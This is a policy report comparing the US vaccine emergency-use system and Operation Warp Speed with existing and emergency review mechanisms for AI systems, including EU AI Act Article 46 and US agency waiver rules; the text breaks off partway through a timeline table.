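# Operation Warp Speed and emergency use authorization as precedents for shortened AI oversight

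## How vaccines and AI systems are normally reviewed

Safety review is the examination of a product before the public may use it and, in some fields, for as long as it stays in use. Vaccine review is among the strictest. In the United States, a company may not ordinarily market a new vaccine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medicines, has judged it safe and effective. AI developers do not need approval from any US authority to release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

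The vaccine system moved faster in 2020 under pressure from the Covid-19 pandemic. Two vaccines came into use less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus, with help from a federal programme called Operation Warp Speed and a legal device called emergency use authorization. The episode left a long public record of what happens when a government shortens safety review in a crisis. That record is an obvious place to look for hints about AI, since a government might one day want an AI system in use before anyone has finished checking it.

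### The ordinary path of a vaccine

A vaccine exposes the immune system to a piece or a weakened version of a germ, so that the body can respond quickly when it meets the real one. Researchers first study the vaccine in the laboratory and then in animals, where they look for an immune response and signs of harm. According to the FDA's *Vaccine Development*, a guide for the public, the company must send the agency these results and a description of how it makes the vaccine before injecting any volunteers. FDA staff check whether the company ran the studies properly and whether testing the vaccine in people is reasonably safe.

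Human trials then run in three phases, each under a written plan called a protocol.

| Phase | Volunteers | What the researchers want to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, generally healthy | Does the vaccine cause bad reactions as the dose rises, and does the immune system respond at all? |
| 2 | Hundreds, of varying health and background | Which dose gives a good immune response, and what are the common short-term side effects? |
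| 3 | Thousands | Do vaccinated people fall ill less often than people who got a placebo, and what less common side effects appear? |

Phase 2 trials mostly measure responses in the blood. Phase 3 trials compare the number of disease cases in a vaccinated group and a control group, so this is the phase that can show whether the vaccine protects people. Phase 3 is also larger. *How Vaccines are Developed and Approved for Use*, from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives a usual range of 1,000 to 3,000 people, compared with 100 to 300 in phase 2. Trials in children generally follow testing in adults.

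While the trials run, FDA inspectors visit the factory, and the company has to show that one batch, or "lot", matches the next. The trials test only the batches that volunteers receive, so the results are of little use to the public if the plant cannot make the same vaccine again. When the trials and the manufacturing work are complete, the company applies for a biologics licence, the ordinary full approval. A team that typically includes physicians, statisticians, chemists and inspectors reviews the application. The FDA sometimes also asks a committee of outside experts to discuss the data in public, but it does not have to follow their advice.

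Scrutiny continues after a vaccine is approved. The manufacturer may not ship each lot of vaccine until the FDA releases it, and federal agencies keep watching for harms that the trials were too small or too short to catch. One of their tools is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which accepts reports of suspected reactions from anyone. The FDA can also require the manufacturer to run further studies.

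The FDA gives no fixed timetable for vaccine development and review. HSToday, a homeland-security news outlet, put the typical process at about ten years or longer, and the CDC says the laboratory research often takes 10 to 15 years. Both figures are rough, and they measure somewhat different things.

Part of the wait has little to do with safety. In *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, two vaccine companies explained that they normally take the steps one after another partly to limit their financial risk. Each phase is expensive, especially the late ones, and the results of one phase help a company judge whether the next is likely to succeed. If a government agrees to cover the losses, it can remove some of that delay without changing the evidence.

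### Operation Warp Speed and emergency use authorization

Operation Warp Speed was a partnership between the US health and defense departments, launched on 15 May 2020, that funded and coordinated the development, manufacture and delivery of Covid-19 vaccines. Its goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. According to the GAO, the departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Some of that money paid for at-risk manufacturing, which means making a product in quantity before anyone knows whether it works.

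An emergency use authorization, or EUA, is a temporary permission from the FDA to use a medical product in a declared emergency, on less evidence than full approval requires. The FDA expected vaccine manufacturers to continue their trials after authorization and seek full approval, according to its *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines Explained*. The first two Covid-19 vaccines, from Pfizer/BioNTech and Moderna, received EUAs in December 2020.

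Operation Warp Speed supplied money, contracts and logistics, while the FDA still decided whether to allow a vaccine into use. People often confuse the program with emergency use authorization, which was the FDA's decision.

### Three ways to shorten oversight

"Faster review" can mean three quite different things, and much of the argument about the pandemic comes from mixing them up.

In an overlapped review, the authority gets the usual evidence sooner because steps run at the same time. Some of the Warp Speed companies, for example, ran certain animal studies alongside human trials instead of finishing them first. The burden of overlapping falls mainly on whoever pays for steps that turn out to be wasted, though early volunteers may bear some of it too, because they enter a trial when researchers know less. The GAO found that all of the companies still gathered initial safety and antibody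 data from a small number of people before starting large trials.

An authority can also lower its standard, letting a product into use on less evidence than it normally requires. The FDA did this with the Covid-19 EUAs. It was willing to consider an interim analysis, made before the planned end of a phase 3 trial, if at least half of the vaccinated participants had two months of follow-up after their last dose. Two months of data could not show whether protection would last a year. But according to *Why were the COVID-19 vaccines authorized on an emergency basis*, an explainer from FactCheck.org, the agency required more of these vaccines than of an ordinary EUA product, which only has to meet a "may be effective" standard and pass a weighing of benefits against risks.

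An authority that waives review lets a product into use without examining it first. In March 2020 the FDA allowed companies to sell Covid-19 antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without first reviewing them. The makers had to notify the agency and state that they had validated their tests. Until the FDA reviewed a test itself, a hospital buying it had little to rely on beyond the manufacturer's claims.

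A product's review can be sped up in more than one way. The Covid-19 vaccines had overlapping review steps and also entered use under a lowered standard, the emergency use authorization (EUA), so critics who called them rushed and officials who denied cutting corners were both partly right. The FDA wrote at the time that the effort had "not sacrificed scientific standards, integrity of the vaccine review process, or safety". That fairly describes running steps in parallel, but it is harder to apply to the EUA, which is meant to allow a decision before all the usual evidence exists.

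Each of the three definitions also assumes a normal review to depart from. For vaccines this is the licensing process, but for AI it is much less settled.

### What review of AI systems exists in December 2026

Most testing of frontier models takes place inside the companies that build them. Before release, a developer runs pre-deployment evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. Several developers have tied these tests to "if-then commitments", under which the company will apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. A developer might promise, for instance, to tighten security and access once a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) sees some merit in this approach because it settles who must act without anyone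 having to predict when. The paper also points out that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, examines what AI regulators might learn from the FDA. It describes a system in which a developer agrees its test protocol with the regulator and must then prove its case at a series of "approval gates". The FDA can also inspect the developer's data and processes. By contrast, a frontier AI developer in the United States largely chooses its own tests and pass mark, and interprets the results itself.

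The government also tests AI models, but participation is voluntary. The main federal tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give the government early versions of their models so that CAISI can assess their capabilities and security before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A June 2026 executive order added a scheme that lets developers offer the government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to selected partners, and OpenAI said that it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

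Outsiders cannot easily judge how thorough these tests are. The order directs agencies to measure advanced cyber capabilities, which leaves out many other ways a model could do harm. The White House settled its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI does publish some of its work. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of federal AI policy, lists evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary joint assessment, with Britain's AI Security Institute, of the cyber abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The audit found no public record yet of how agencies use the findings when they buy software or protect infrastructure.

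Private and non-profit evaluators outside the company also test models or check developers' safety work. Their access depends largely on what the developer will grant. This is starting to become more formal. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Hiring an auditor is still different from having to satisfy a regulator.

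Binding rules come from the European Union and from some US states. The EU AI Act calls for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to pass a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses them. In many cases the provider carries out this assessment itself. For developers of general-purpose models, the main duty is to document the model. Those with the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. General-purpose models do not need an EU licence before release.

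The law firm Steptoe regards those general-purpose rules as the closest counterpart to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), most of which took effect on 1 January 2026. As Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains, the heaviest duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue of $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. It must also publish a transparency report on a new model at or before deployment, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A developer can meet that deadline by publishing the report on launch day, so the state may learn the test results only when the public does.

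SB 53 does more once something has gone wrong. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a public-safety authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). Large developers must also send the state periodic summaries of the risks from models they use internally, because a company may use a powerful model for months before selling it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to fall under the main duties.

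*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, but requires them to disclose it and gives public bodies some means of checking it. These frameworks may not last in their present form. According to the Wilson Center, the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers inconsistent with its policy.

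None of these layers amounts to an approval. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the June order as disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. No other US law requires a frontier model to pass a government examination before release, though an AI product sold as a medical device can still need the FDA's permission for that use. The government also has other ways to restrict a model. In June 2026, it used a temporary export control to limit foreign access to one of Anthropic's systems after the company's partners reported ways around the system's safeguards.

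So AI has little formal review for a crisis to shorten. A crisis could still reduce the time developers spend on their own tests, the voluntary window for government testers, the work of outside auditors, and the duties under European and state law. A government in a hurry might press for the same tests sooner, accept fewer of them, or use a system with no examination.

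## What emergency laws allow for medicines and for AI

In the United States, section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the basis of every emergency use authorization, allows medicines to be used before regulators have finished examining them. The closest equivalent for AI is Article 46 of the EU AI Act, which lets a national authority allow a high-risk system onto the market before its conformity assessment is complete. A White House memorandum also lets US federal agencies waive safeguards on the AI they use.

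### How section 564 works

An authorization starts with an official finding of danger. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* sets out four kinds of finding. The secretary of homeland security can find a heightened risk of attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent, and the secretary of defense can find a similar risk to American forces. The health secretary can find a public health emergency that affects national security or the health of Americans abroad. The government can also rely on an earlier finding that a particular agent is a "material threat". Any of the three secretaries can make a finding before an emergency begins if there is a "significant potential" for one.

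After a finding, the health secretary may declare that circumstances justify emergency authorizations. The secretary made the finding for Covid-19 on 4 February 2020, when the United States had confirmed only about a dozen cases.

The declaration does not let any product into use. The FDA, acting for the health secretary, judges each product separately and may authorize it only after reaching four conclusions:

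1. The agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
2. It is reasonable to believe, on all the available scientific evidence, that the product "may be effective" against that disease.
3. The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
4. No adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

"May be effective" is a much weaker test than the one for full approval. The statute calls for data from well-controlled trials only "if available", so the FDA could lawfully authorize a product based on laboratory and animal results. The agency asked for far more evidence on the Covid-19 vaccines, but that was its own policy in 2020, and it could change that policy in another crisis.

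Officials weigh potential benefits and risks as well as known ones. They may count a benefit that no trial has yet shown, provided they also count possible harms that nobody has yet seen. The statute gives no guidance on how much weight to give either. The rule on alternatives is more concrete. An alternative must be available as well as approved to block an authorization, so an approved drug that has run out does not block one.

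The FDA then attaches conditions. As far as is practicable, it must ensure that health workers and recipients know the product has only an emergency authorization, what its significant benefits and risks are, and how much about them remains unknown. It must also arrange for the reporting of adverse events and require manufacturers to keep records that it can inspect. The FDA may also limit who distributes or administers the product, require further data on safety and effectiveness, and relax the usual rules on good manufacturing practice. Emergency use is not legally a clinical trial, so the rules that protect trial volunteers do not apply, and patients depend heavily on the information these conditions require.

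Recipients must also learn that they have an "option to accept or refuse" the product, and what the consequences of refusing are, if any. In 2021 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that section 564 guarantees this information but does not stop an employer or a school from requiring a vaccine that has only an EUA. For national security reasons, the president can waive soldiers' option to refuse. If time is short, the U.S. Code also allows the military to give soldiers the required information afterwards, within 30 days.

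The FDA must review each authorization periodically. It may revise or revoke one if the emergency has passed, if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if the change is otherwise needed to protect public health or safety. Revocation is optional, so even a product that no longer meets the criteria does not lose its authorization automatically. Section 564 also describes these decisions as "committed to agency discretion", which in American law largely prevents courts from reviewing them. The main outside check is that the FDA must promptly publish every authorization and revocation, with its reasons.

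### From anthrax vaccination to pandemics

Section 564 developed during a dispute over vaccinating soldiers. In 1998 the Pentagon began requiring troops to be vaccinated against anthrax, and it punished some who refused. Six people sued in 2003, arguing that the FDA had never properly approved the vaccine for use against inhaled anthrax, the form that a weapon would spread. If they were right, the military needed either their consent or a presidential waiver. A federal judge ruled for them that December. The FDA then tried to settle the question with a new rule, but the judge ruled for them again in October 2004.

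Congress was writing the emergency power during the same months. The Congressional Research Service (2018) traces section 564 to the Project BioShield Act of 2004, a law meant to prepare the country for biological and similar attacks. But the amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress first passed a version in November 2003. That version covered only military emergencies, and the BioShield Act extended it to civilians in July 2004.

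The FDA issued its first EUA in January 2005, for the anthrax vaccine. The authorization let the Pentagon resume vaccinating troops, but only those who agreed. The next major use came in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when the FDA authorized wider use of two approved antiviral drugs, along with diagnostic tests and respirators. Later that year it authorized peramivir, an antiviral it had not approved for any use. Before Covid-19, the government had used EUAs mostly for familiar products or small groups of patients, so it had little experience giving a new product to hundreds of millions of people.

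### Why authorizations can outlast the emergency

The swine flu authorizations ended in June 2010, when the public health emergency did. At the time, a declaration under section 564 expired after a year unless the secretary renewed it, and one made on public health grounds depended on a formal public health emergency under a separate law. Congress removed both limits in 2013. A declaration now continues until the secretary finds that the circumstances behind it have ended, or until the product's approval status changes.

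The Covid-19 public health emergency expired on 11 May 2023, but existing EUAs for Covid-19 devices stayed in force, according to the FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs*. One authorization on the agency's list, for a heart-screening tool, dates from 15 March 2023, eight weeks before the emergency ended. By November 2023 the FDA had ended a group of pandemic policies under which it had chosen not to enforce some of its ordinary rules for devices, but the EUAs, which had a firmer legal basis, remained in force.

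This arrangement sensibly aims to keep hospitals from suddenly losing a device they rely on because an official emergency has ended, and the FDA was urging manufacturers to prepare for the return to normal rules. Section 564, however, puts little pressure on a company to get its product approved. Once an authorization for an unapproved product has lasted a year, the secretary must explain to the company in writing what stands in the way of approval and what each side should do about it, but the authorization does not lapse if the company makes no progress.

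### Who pays for injuries

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, or PREP Act, limits who can sue when an emergency product causes harm. The health secretary issues a declaration, separate from the one under section 564, that describes the products it covers. Manufacturers, distributors, the officials who run the programme and the health workers who give the product are then immune from most injury lawsuits under federal and state law. People can sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence in a federal court in Washington. Other injured people can apply to a federal compensation fund, generally within a year of receiving the product.

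The secretary issued the Covid-19 declaration on 10 March 2020. The next day, President Trump told the health department to use the PREP Act and section 564 together to get general-use respirators to health workers, because experts expected a shortage.

Immunity from liability makes companies more willing to supply a product before they finish testing it. It also removes one of the usual reasons for caution, the threat of damages, when there is the least evidence about the product. The reporting and record-keeping conditions in section 564 partly make up for this because they apply whether or not anyone can sue.

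### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 46 of the EU AI Act, a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, decides on one specific system at a time. It needs a justified request and "exceptional reasons" of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. No minister has to declare an emergency first. The permission applies only in the authority's own country.

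The authority may grant the request only if it concludes that the system already meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. So Article 46 has no counterpart to the "may be effective" standard for medicines. On paper, it defers the formal assessment but keeps the standard. This resembles an overlapped review, except that the public is exposed to the system before the assessment is finished. It is hard to know whether a system complies before then, and Article 46 sets no minimum of evidence, so an authority under pressure might accept little more than the provider's own documents.

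A provider that would normally assess its own system has to satisfy a public authority if it asks for an exemption, so the emergency route could bring more outside scrutiny before release than the normal one.

An authorization lasts for a "limited period" while the assessment continues, and the provider must complete the assessment without undue delay. The Act sets no specific time limit for either the authorization or the assessment. It still ties early use more closely to unfinished work than section 564 does, because the authorization exists only to cover the time the assessment takes.

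Police and civil protection authorities can start using a system sooner, without authorization, if public security urgently requires it or if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must then request authorization during the use or afterwards, without undue delay. If the request is refused, they must stop using the system at once and discard everything it produced. Discarding the output does not undo an arrest or evacuation already carried out because of it.

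The national authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states of each authorization, though it may hold back sensitive details of police operations. They have 15 days to object. If nobody does, the authorization counts as justified. If a member state objects, or the Commission believes that the authorization breaks EU law or that the finding of compliance is unfounded, the Commission consults the country and the companies concerned and then decides whether the authorization is justified. If the Commission rejects it, the national authority must withdraw it. Under section 564, no other government body has a comparable veto over the US health secretary.

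Article 46 does not apply to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. For these products, only the exemptions in those laws are available.

### An exemption in force before the duties

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act, did not change the text of Article 46, but it postponed the duties that Article 46 can suspend. These are the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, the requirements it must meet and the obligations of its provider. The starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 46 is in a different part of the Act and kept its original date, so the exemption is in force while almost none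 of the duties it can suspend apply yet.

The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities, not to a crisis. The delay still relieves far more systems than Article 46 could, since that article applies to one system and one country at a time. Its effects may also last, because a system that reaches the market before the new dates is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

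The same regulation makes it uncertain whether a frontier developer seeking an emergency exemption under Article 46 for one of its own high-risk products would apply to a national authority or to the Commission's AI Office. It gives the AI Office sole charge of supervising many systems in which one company built both the application and the underlying general-purpose model. Its preamble describes the office as having all the powers of a market surveillance authority, but the binding text lists particular powers and does not mention Article 46.

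### The national security exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) explains that this holds whether a public body or a private company is involved. The exclusion is broader than the one the EU's Court of Justice recognized in a 2020 ruling, which reserved the national security exception for purely governmental activity. The court could narrow the exclusion if someone brings a case.

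A system used for national security falls outside the Act, while public security is only a ground for an exemption under Article 46. The court treats a threat to national security as severe and either present or foreseeable, and a threat to public security as more general and permanent. Vogiatzoglou doubts that anyone can apply this distinction reliably, particularly a developer who has to decide before sale which rules will cover a product. After a terrorist attack, a government could describe the same surveillance tool either way. If it cited public security, it would need an authorization that the Commission could overturn, but if it cited national security, it would be free from the Act's assessment, time limits and notice.

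There are limits on how far a government could use this exclusion. A system that the police also use for ordinary law enforcement has to comply with the Act, and data protection law still applies to personal data from private companies such as internet providers. Developers may also find it unprofitable to build a separate version for security agencies. For these reasons, Vogiatzoglou suspects that the exclusion may matter more as a show of power by member states than in daily practice. That seems plausible in normal times, but in an emergency a government might care much less about the cost of a second version.

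### Waivers inside US agencies

The United States has no general AI statute to suspend, but it has rules for how its own agencies use AI. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) applies its main safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, maintain human oversight and, where appropriate, give people a way to appeal.

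An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a specific system, even without an emergency. The officer must find in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it with supporting evidence to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and must certify every year that the waiver remains valid. The agency must also publish a summary where the law permits. No one outside the agency has to approve the waiver, and the officer can renew it indefinitely. FAS, a science-policy group, notes that the 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced also had a waiver process.

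Agencies can avoid the safeguards without a waiver. M-25-21 exempts pilot programmes of limited scale and duration if the chief AI officer certifies them. An agency can also decide that a use is not high-impact, which leaves it with no waiver to justify and renew each year. When the deadline for adopting the safeguards arrived in April 2026, FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had complied, some had reclassified uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. FedScoop found that the health department had listed nearly 450 uses of AI and classified only two as high-impact, though the published entries did not show whether it had misclassified any. In August, the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's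 *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

The Department of Homeland Security has gone further. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, its chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the department's AI policy, including its list of prohibited uses. One prohibition covers improper large-scale surveillance and predictions of people's future behaviour. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that the officer can lift a prohibition with no independent review, public notice or end date. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the tests in M-25-21 should still apply to the safeguards it imposes. But this requirement may do little to protect prohibitions that the department added on its own.

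### The three regimes compared

| | Section 564: US medical products | Article 46: high-risk AI in the EU | M-25-21 waiver: US agencies' own AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Declaration based on an actual or potential emergency, or a material threat | Exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, the environment or key assets | Requirement would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations |
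| **Decider** | Health secretary, through the FDA | National market surveillance authority, subject to the Commission | The agency's own chief AI officer |
| **Evidence required** | Product "may be effective", benefits outweigh risks, no adequate alternative | Authority concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements | Written risk assessment of the particular system and its context |
| **Time limit** | None fixed; ends with the declaration or on revocation | "Limited period" while the assessment continues | None fixed; yearly certification |
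| **Duties after release** | Inform recipients, report adverse events, keep records | Finish the assessment without undue delay | Follow the remaining safeguards; reassess the waiver if conditions change significantly |
| **Publication** | Prompt public notice with reasons | Notice to the Commission and member states | Report to the budget office; public summary where the law permits |
| **Liability** | PREP Act immunity if a separate declaration covers the product | No special immunity | No special immunity |

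Large parts of AI fall outside all three. Section 564 applies to AI only when the software counts as a medical device, as a few pandemic tools did. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from its high-impact safeguards. The Pentagon has its own waiver board. No federal pre-release review applies when an American bank or employer buys an AI system, or when a developer uses a powerful new model internally, so they have no review to seek an exemption from.

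Frontier models are the most important gap. Article 46 could cover a high-risk product built on such a model but not the model itself, and the United States has no approval requirement to waive. No AI law provides for public notice, incident reports and a duty to finish testing when a model is released early in a crisis, as section 564 does for a vaccine. If the federal government wanted those terms, it would have to negotiate them with the developer or find another legal basis for them.

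## Where Operation Warp Speed saved time

Section 564 allowed the FDA to decide early on a Covid-19 vaccine, but the agency still needed trial results and the country still needed doses. Operation Warp Speed paid to have both ready sooner, mainly by starting expensive steps before anyone knew whether they would be needed. That put public money at risk, which is different from giving up evidence, although the vaccine effort also gave up some evidence.

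### Money and leadership

Many informed observers thought the goal of 300 million doses, with the first by January 2021, was impossible. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations Beyond COVID Vaccines?*, cite an estimate that fewer than 7% of vaccine candidates sponsored outside industry are ever licensed. Their study is the fullest economic account of the programme, but it is sympathetic and draws on an interview with Robert Kadlec, one of the programme's architects.

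Estimates of Operation Warp Speed's cost range from $18 billion to $30 billion. D'Souza and colleagues use the Congressional Research Service's figure of $18 billion, but report that Kadlec and another official put it at $26 billion to $30 billion. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), an audit of vaccine supply, counted at least $20 billion in commitments by mid-March 2021. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods, since the government kept buying doses after it dropped the programme's name in January 2021. Even the highest estimate is only slightly more than the $26 billion that economists estimated the pandemic was costing the United States each day.

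Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), directed the programme's science, and Gustave Perna, an army general who specialized in logistics, directed its operations. They worked under a board that could make decisions without White House clearance, according to *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023), an essay from the Institute for Progress. Two of the four economists' co-authors worked at that think tank. Each vaccine had its own team of specialists from government and industry, and the programme stationed officers in factories to report problems. Every federal agency except the FDA had to tell the team leader before speaking to a manufacturer.

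### Six candidates and three technologies

Officials looked for vaccine candidates that had good early data, could enter phase 3 trials between July and November 2020, and could plausibly be made in quantities above 100 million doses by mid-2021. They chose six, which used three technologies. An mRNA vaccine delivers genetic instructions that cause the body's cells to make the "spike" protein found on the surface of the virus. A viral-vector vaccine uses a different, disabled virus to carry the instructions. A protein vaccine contains the spike protein itself, with an added ingredient to strengthen the immune response. Researchers did not have to grow the coronavirus to make any of them, which was faster and safer.

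The dates and awards below come mostly from the Department of Defense's *Coronavirus* (2021), an official timeline of the programme.

| Company | Technology | Largest award announced by August 2020 | Start of phase 3 | First US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | 27 July 2020 | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.5 billion | 27 July 2020 | 18 December 2020 |
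| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | 29 August 2020 | None |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | $1 billion | 23 September 2020 | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | 28 December 2020 | After March 2021 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $2 billion | After March 2021 | None |

Vaccines that share a technology tend to fail together, and this was the main reason for backing several types. D'Souza and colleagues illustrate this with a model that other economists built from the candidates available in 2020. Suppose a government can fund four candidates. The four most promising each had a 28.8% chance of success. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴, or 74.3%. But three of the four used inactivated virus, an older technology, and if it did not work against Covid-19, all three would fail. Accounting for this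 lowers the chance to 63.1% in the model. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA candidate raises it to 65.8%, even though that candidate had only a 21.6% chance by itself.

These probabilities are rough, and sceptics at the time put mRNA's chance of success close to zero. The reasoning still explains why a cautious funder might back an unproven technology and why some economists wanted a bigger programme. In May 2020, a group of them called for $70 billion to support 15 to 20 candidates. In the model, the best portfolio of six has a 74.5% chance of producing at least one vaccine, and the best portfolio of twenty has an 87.3% chance.

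### Buying doses and factories early

An advance purchase is a contract to buy a product that does not yet have approval. In the simplest case, the government agreed in July 2020 to pay Pfizer $19.50 a dose for 100 million doses, and Pfizer took no federal money for development. Economists call this "pull" funding because the company is paid only if it succeeds, whereas "push" funding covers a company's costs whether it succeeds or fails.

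Pull funding protects the taxpayer from paying for failures, but it is an expensive way to attract companies with a low chance of success. D'Souza and colleagues give an example with two companies, each of which must spend $1 billion to develop a vaccine. One has a 50% chance of success and the other 10%. The second company will take part only if success pays at least $10 billion, and a government that offers everyone the same terms must offer the first company $10 billion too. The government's expected bill is $10 billion × (0.5 + 0.1), or $6 billion, whereas paying both companies' costs directly would take $2 billion. But a company with its costs covered has less reason to finish the job or to avoid inflating its expenses, so D'Souza and colleagues favour a mixture. Operation Warp Speed used both methods, giving most of the companies help with their costs as well as a purchase contract.

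Some of the push money went into at-risk manufacturing, which means building production capacity while trials are still running. A company normally waits for approval before it equips a large factory. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) describes how the government took over the financial risk by paying for this capacity. The contracts included payment and termination terms meant to limit the loss if a vaccine failed. D'Souza and colleagues cite a calculation that if the early funding brought the programme's capacity forward by three months, it reduced the pandemic's harm in the United States by $390 billion. The three months is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure.

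Because manufacturing started early, health workers could give the first injections on 14 December 2020, three days after the FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine. But early manufacturing produced fewer doses than promised. Slaoui had predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, which BioCentury, a biotechnology news service, judged roughly ten times too high. By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what Pfizer and Moderna were due to supply by the end of March.

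### Overlapping trials and priority supplies

The companies also removed pauses between the phases of their trials. One told the GAO that it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but that this time it took three weeks. The company was describing its own review, although the Institute for Progress attributes the same saving to a shorter queue at the FDA. All five companies that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1. They already had early results, and they continued to observe the phase 1 volunteers while the larger trials began.

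Operation Warp Speed equipped trial sites in advance, including five military hospitals and clinics, and started preparing for phase 3 while companies were still applying to begin phase 1. It also agreed with the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, on common measures of success across the trials. Nearly half a million Americans volunteered through a national network within months, according to Science News' *How COVID-19 vaccines were made so quickly without cutting corners*, and Pfizer enrolled more than 43,000 people in just under 16 weeks.

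Manufacturers struggled to get chemicals, disposable bags for growing cells, and other supplies. Staff at one plant told the GAO that they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within one week. The government responded by using the Defense Production Act to move chosen contracts to the front of suppliers' queues, and had done so for 18 supply contracts by December 2020. It also paid for new capacity to make vials and syringes, sped up visas for foreign engineers, and arranged to lend 16 defense staff to two plants as quality inspectors. Priority orders make other customers wait longer.

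The FDA moved staff onto Covid-19 vaccines and examined trial data as it arrived, a practice known as rolling submission, so that reviewers didn't receive everything at the end. The agency also told companies early what it would expect of them. D'Souza and colleagues describe one case in which turning a letter into formal guidance took two weeks instead of the usual year. The final review took 21 days for Pfizer's vaccine and 19 for Moderna's.

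### The sequential timeline and the actual one

In August 2020 the Department of Defense published *Operation Warp Speed Accelerated Vaccine Process*, a chart showing a typical vaccine schedule of 73 months beside a planned one of 14. Moderna's vaccine makes a good comparison because its early dates are well documented.

| Step | Typical length in the Pentagon's chart | Moderna's vaccine | Approximate saving |
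|---|---|---|---|
| Research and animal studies before human trials | 8 months | 10 January to 16 March 2020, about 2 months | 6 months |
| Human trials | 42 to 44 months | 16 March to the end of November, about 8½ months | 35 months |
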